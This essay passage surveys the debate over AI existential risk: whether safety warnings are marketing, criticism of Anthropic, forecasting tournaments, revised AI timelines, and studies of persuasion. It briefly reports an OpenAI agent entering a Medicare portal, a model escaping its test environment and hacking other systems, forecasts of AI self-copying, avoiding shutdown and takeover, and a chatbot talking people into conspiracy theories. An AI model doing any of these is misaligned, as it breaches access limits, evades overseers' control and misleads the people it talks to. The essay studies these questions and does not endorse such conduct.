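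Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, has a stronger objection. If "superintelligence" means an AI that can get past any security control, then security is useless by definition. He says people who think this way will put all their effort into alignment and neglect ordinary precautions. He points to the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, by writing to a public inbox. Korman is right that a definition can't show that real safeguards will fail. But the newest models did get into the hardened Zero Energy network, so it is reasonable to want a second line of defence, and companies can work on both security and alignment.

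### What marketing would look like

The charge of marketing does make predictions, and the events of the autumn bear on several of them:

| If the warnings were marketing, we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|
| People to stop warning once they leave | Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon all warned the public after they had left |
| Talk of the product's power, but not of the company's failings | Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence |
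| Benefits for the industry's image and share prices | Stocks fell, and the public grew more afraid |
| A more cheerful message for investors | Max Tegmark says that Anthropic described self-improvement to them as its "competitive advantage" |
| Proposals that burden others more than the company | Anthropic accepted evaluators before its rivals had to, but critics say its draft bill would weaken state laws |
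| No loss of speed | Anthropic went on building, and had already dropped its promise to pause unsafe development |

The employees' behaviour is hard to explain as marketing. According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions. That is better evidence of sincerity than the post by his former colleague Drake Thomas, who said that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether Thomas would still do so when the shares went on sale. Even a real sacrifice shows only that someone believes what he says, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

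Before Coxon left, another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a warning that the "world is in peril", as Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported. A campaign to advertise Anthropic would be unlikely to rely on people resigning from it.

The company's behaviour fits the suspicion of marketing better, but it is also what one would expect from managers who are truly afraid but determined to win. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Coxon describes them in roughly those terms, as people who understand the stakes, believe that nobody else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must build the technology themselves. He doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners now, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but he fears that competition will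 eventually force even a careful company to do so.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, before Anthropic's sale of shares, the Center for AI Safety and many public figures endorsed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also said Anthropic used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, had quietly weakened its safety pledges, and had lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

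The signatories agree about little else. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Steven Pinker, who finds that idea preposterous. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Émile Torres, who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement, signed too. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also highlighted Guillaume Verdon, who, as "Beff Jezos", promotes accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible.

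They could all sign because the statement concerns Anthropic's conduct and takes no position on how likely extinction is. The company is reckless if it is racing towards a real danger, and if the danger is imaginary, it is frightening people while it gathers power. The signatures are therefore no sign that either Pinker or Soares has adopted the other's view.

The charge of "safety branding" also differs from Ball and Lennard's suspicion that talk of danger is itself advertising. The signatories object to Anthropic advertising itself as a company that can be trusted with the danger. A reader could agree with them and also think, like Soares, that Anthropic's warnings are too mild.

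Most of the evidence is public. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause, its refusal to support a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and a share-sale filing disclosing that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Those interests are a reason to check the facts cited, and they can be checked. But the institute goes too far when it writes that "experts agree" that racing to build self-improving AI will rapidly create systems nobody can control. Experts, including the institute's ally Pinker, disagree about that.

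Hypocrisy doesn't refute a warning, any more than a doctor's smoking shows that cigarettes are safe. Suspicion should fall on the step from "this could kill everyone" to "so we had better build it first". Some of the people who gave the warning lost a good deal of money by doing so, whereas the belief in building it first has made Anthropic's founders very rich. That belief is also much harder for outsiders to test, since nobody can observe what the race would have been like without Anthropic. Dave Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power" and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

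## What happens when sceptics and worriers compare forecasts

One way round arguments about motive is to reward people for being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on the dangers in question or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but the two groups' forecasts didn't converge.

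In results published in July 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Because no prize can depend on whether people still exist in 2100, forecasters could be rewarded directly for accuracy only on the short-term questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31.

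The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
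| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so these figures don't show what experts in general believe. People picked for extreme answers also tend to give milder ones when asked again, which could explain some of the fall from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

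Each group could summarise the other's case well, which counts against the idea that they disagree because they haven't understood each other. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

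The odds form of Bayes' rule helps explain why the gap persists. To move from 0.12% to 20%, the median sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise her forecast only to 1.2%. The same evidence would raise the median worried participant's forecast from 20% to 71%, so the gap in percentage points would widen even though both had interpreted the evidence in the same way. Equally strong reassuring evidence would lower his forecast to 2.4%, much closer to hers.

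By the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, which is at least close to what the METR question was about. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for their forecasts again.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that they relied on such arguments because of their position rather than a taste for theory, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed but thought this didn't help their case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them. This reader wrote that if such an argument can't persuade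 a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough.

That is a reasonable inference, and it would be stronger if the records in question included good forecasts about AI.

### An underestimate of AI, and what follows from it

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

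| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions would give a ratio of about 65, but only if the questions were independent. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the right ratio is probably closer to 2.5 than to 65.

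One cause of the error may be that forecasters expected too little investment. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch. The superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, or double every seven to eleven years. Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%, or doubling every one to two and a half years. The experts' range, 5.7% to 19.5%, was also far below Epoch's.

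Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended current trends. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The experts' success with AI might therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress, which happened to be correct there.

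Does the underestimate mean that the superforecasters were also wrong about extinction? Not directly. Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe by 2100 only if it becomes very powerful by then. The probability of catastrophe is then

P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already put the first factor, the chance that powerful AI is coming, at 90%. Dividing their overall estimate of 0.12% by 0.9 gives about 0.13% for the second factor, so even certainty that powerful AI was coming would raise their overall estimate only to about 0.13%. The worried group's figure for the second factor is about 23%. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what powerful AI would do, and a reading comprehension test provides little evidence about that.

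The underestimate does give the worriers some indirect support. If AI arrives sooner, there is less time to learn how to control it and more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. The underestimate also weakens the assumption that the world changes slowly, on which the sceptics' date of 2450 partly rests. But the tournament gives no general reason to trust the better forecasters on extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk.

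Forecasters underestimated AI progress again after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with events, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected only slightly faster progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd reports his own failures too, such as giving this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

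### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

People who expected AI to move quickly have been surprised too. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

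The change in November was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member of the team, had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole team now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

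The main reason was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, which gives a speedup of about 1.7-fold from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This miss is similar in scale to the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad, and the team says it hasn't worked out which part of the model was wrong.

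They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. Most of these methods depend heavily on data from one company, so they aren't fully independent evidence. METR's plausible range for the acceleration also starts at 1.3. At that figure, AI's share would be only about 1.2, and there would be much less reason to change the forecast.

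The estimate has also influenced people outside the project. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had criticised Yudkowsky for underrating what people can learn from earlier failures, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Many others remain sceptical.

The new dates, like the tournament's questions about test scores, concern the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues also claim that companies are not on track to align such a system, and this is the claim that would have to persuade the sceptics of 2023.

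### Finding the premise that divides two people

The adversarial collaboration needed 22 people and eight weeks. Koçak and colleagues wanted a method that works without the participants, so they analysed podcast interviews. Their language models turn each conclusion into a chain of premises of five types: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgements. The models also supply any premise that an argument needs but the speaker never stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise. Speakers left value judgements unstated most often, in 42.5% of cases.

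Two models analyse every chain separately, and a third compares their work with the source and decides the final result. Two people who checked 200 chains had no reservations about 196 of them.

The researchers next paired every optimistic chain about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them the conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs the models looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally about every type of premise, the two columns below would match:

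| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

For example, Yann LeCun, in his argument with Roman Yampolskiy, concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He argues that each of us will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate us, and that this assistant will block manipulation as a filter blocks spam. He also argues that every past breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that discoveries in AI spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

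Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence for ever is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. He says guaranteeing permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. He assumes, without saying so, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He adds that AI will keep modifying itself, and that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

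The models found three root disagreements here: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs can make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster nobody could recover from. The method labels the last one factual, but both men could accept the same history and still disagree about whether AI is comparable to the cases in it.

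Laying out the premises also makes a weak one easier to see. Perpetual motion would break a law of physics, but no comparable law forbids safe software. Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety, disaster may still be unlikely. A system with a 0.01% chance of failing catastrophically each year has about a 99% chance of getting through a century without such a failure. To reach a high probability of disaster, Yampolskiy needs his premises about self-modification and second chances, which are the ones LeCun disputes.

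The corpus covers only the guests of one podcast and the reasons they gave in public, which may not be the reasons that convinced them. Still, the method can detect conflicts over values, since these made up a third of the disagreements in the debate about AI companions. In the adversarial collaboration, too, different expectations about AI and society appeared to be the main source of disagreement about catastrophe.

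Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can narrow disputes of this kind, which is true in principle, but the collaboration found that the answers due by 2030 would narrow this one very little.

### Which messages change people's minds?

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

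The effect depended on how much people already knew. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Nobody in the first group lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Newcomers' estimates may have risen most because they had the most to learn, or because they were least able to spot a flaw. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and it had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper.

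An earlier poll had something closer to a control. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the group that runs the large surveys of AI researchers, describes how about 500 Americans estimated the probability of AI catastrophe before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Their estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

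One of the eleven "arguments" was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, as one commenter suggested. Even so, the ratings are very weak evidence of whether an argument supports its conclusion.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. Another commenter explained that the experts put the risk at around 5%, while readers had started with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so readers who lowered their estimates were taking the experts seriously.

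Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and randomly assigned each to one of four readings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell the most convincing, but no reading had a statistically significant effect on beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

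Field also found that specialists who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Only 21% of those surveyed knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. He suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism, which is possible, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The correlation was also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

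Campaigners usually want to know what makes people act, which is a different question. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages by showing each person 15 sets of four and asking which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last overall. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held that summer, similarly recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and leaving catastrophe until last.

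This may be good advice for a campaign, but neither test measured whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. People may pass over a message about extinction because it frightens them or because they can't think of anything to do about it, whether or not the message is true.

A message's persuasiveness is also poor evidence that it is true. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot could talk people into the theories as well as out of them. To learn whether the Harvard audience was responding to good reasoning, researchers would need to have an equally skilled speaker present a bad argument to a similar audience and see whether its estimates moved as far.
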